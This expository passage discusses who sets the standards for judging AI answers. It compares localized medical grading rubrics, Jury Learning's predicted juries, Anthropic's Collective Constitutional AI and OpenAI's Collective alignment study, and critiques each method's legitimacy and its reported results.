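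Grading criteria that are correct in one country can be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues compared rubrics they had adapted for Japan with direct translations of the originals, which still contained foreign emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines. The two versions ranked 18 models similarly, but the verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria that the team had changed. Repeating the same grading changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the new criteria account for at most around ten percentage points of the difference. A model trained on the translated rubric could learn to give Japanese patients advice that a foreign physician considers correct but that is wrong in Japan.

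Physicians use the rubrics to define what a good answer contains. But OpenAI designed the test and its scoring formula, and whoever trains on the scores decides how much weight to give them relative to other rewards.

### Predicted juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose explicitly whose views a model should follow. Its dataset contains about 108,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a group of more than 17,000. The developer fills a 12-seat jury by describing the jurors, for example by race, gender or politics. A model trained on all the ratings predicts how individual people who fit those descriptions would rate a new comment. The system draws 100 such juries, averages the predicted ratings within each one and takes the median of those averages.

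The jurors are real people, but they never see the new comment. Instead, the model predicts how each of them would rate it. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave one rating for everyone. The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries and analyzed 16 of them. The proportion of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and their verdicts differed from the standard model's on 13.6% of comments. The original raters had also disagreed more about those comments than about the others. But the comparison changed the model as well as the jury, and jury learning predicted ratings better even when the jurors were the comment's own raters. Some verdicts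 may therefore have changed because of better predictions rather than different jurors.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that a developer could vary the jury by subject, keeping six permanent seats and filling the others with people whom each comment concerns. They also propose trying the method on medical decisions, where a jury could reflect a patient's own priorities about quality of life. The method seems better suited to that than to checking doses, because a model can't predict that a physician will notice a mistaken dose of 300 milligrams unless it recognizes the error first. Predicting that a particular physician values independence over a longer life is much like predicting taste.

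The method reduces raters' privacy, because the developer needs personal information about each of them, which could include their race, disability or sexual orientation. The developer also picks the jury and decides which cases go to it, and a biased choice will produce biased verdicts. Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority, but it meets his own conditions only if the developer chooses to make the jurors a random or representative sample. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use its jury to avoid blame, and recommend that companies publish the jury's composition.

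### Principles chosen by the public

The public can choose the rules an AI model uses to judge answers, instead of judging the answers directly. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Anthropic in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive material.

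They selected statements with a measure meant to stop a large group from overruling a smaller one. A statistical method sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller group agree with a statement, and the larger group is twice the size of the smaller. Overall support is 87%, but the score is 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64, below the project's cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

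*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring avoids this only for minorities large and distinctive enough to form a group. Ten people in a group of 400 can lower that group's support for a statement by at most 2.5 percentage points, even if they are the only people the rule would harm.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, while the two models scored about equally on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The study didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI*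 (2025) also points out. Both models had learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the new principles supplemented ordinary raters' votes.

The public's principles also wouldn't settle the choice between the two paracetamol answers. One principle has the AI judge choose the friendliest response, which favors A, while another has it choose clear and concise answers, which favors B. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts, and neither principle helps it recognize a wrong dose. They had also written the 21 statements that started the discussion, excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, set the cutoff, merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions. Huang, Liao and colleagues list these choices, which at least lets others dispute them.

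OpenAI kept more control in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. The company then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

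The 80% agreement depends partly on how the model interpreted the Spec. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI also selected the prompts and generated the answers, which limited what participants could disagree about. Participants judged each case without weighing wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation.

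Researchers and AI models turned the rankings and comments into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI could still decide against them.
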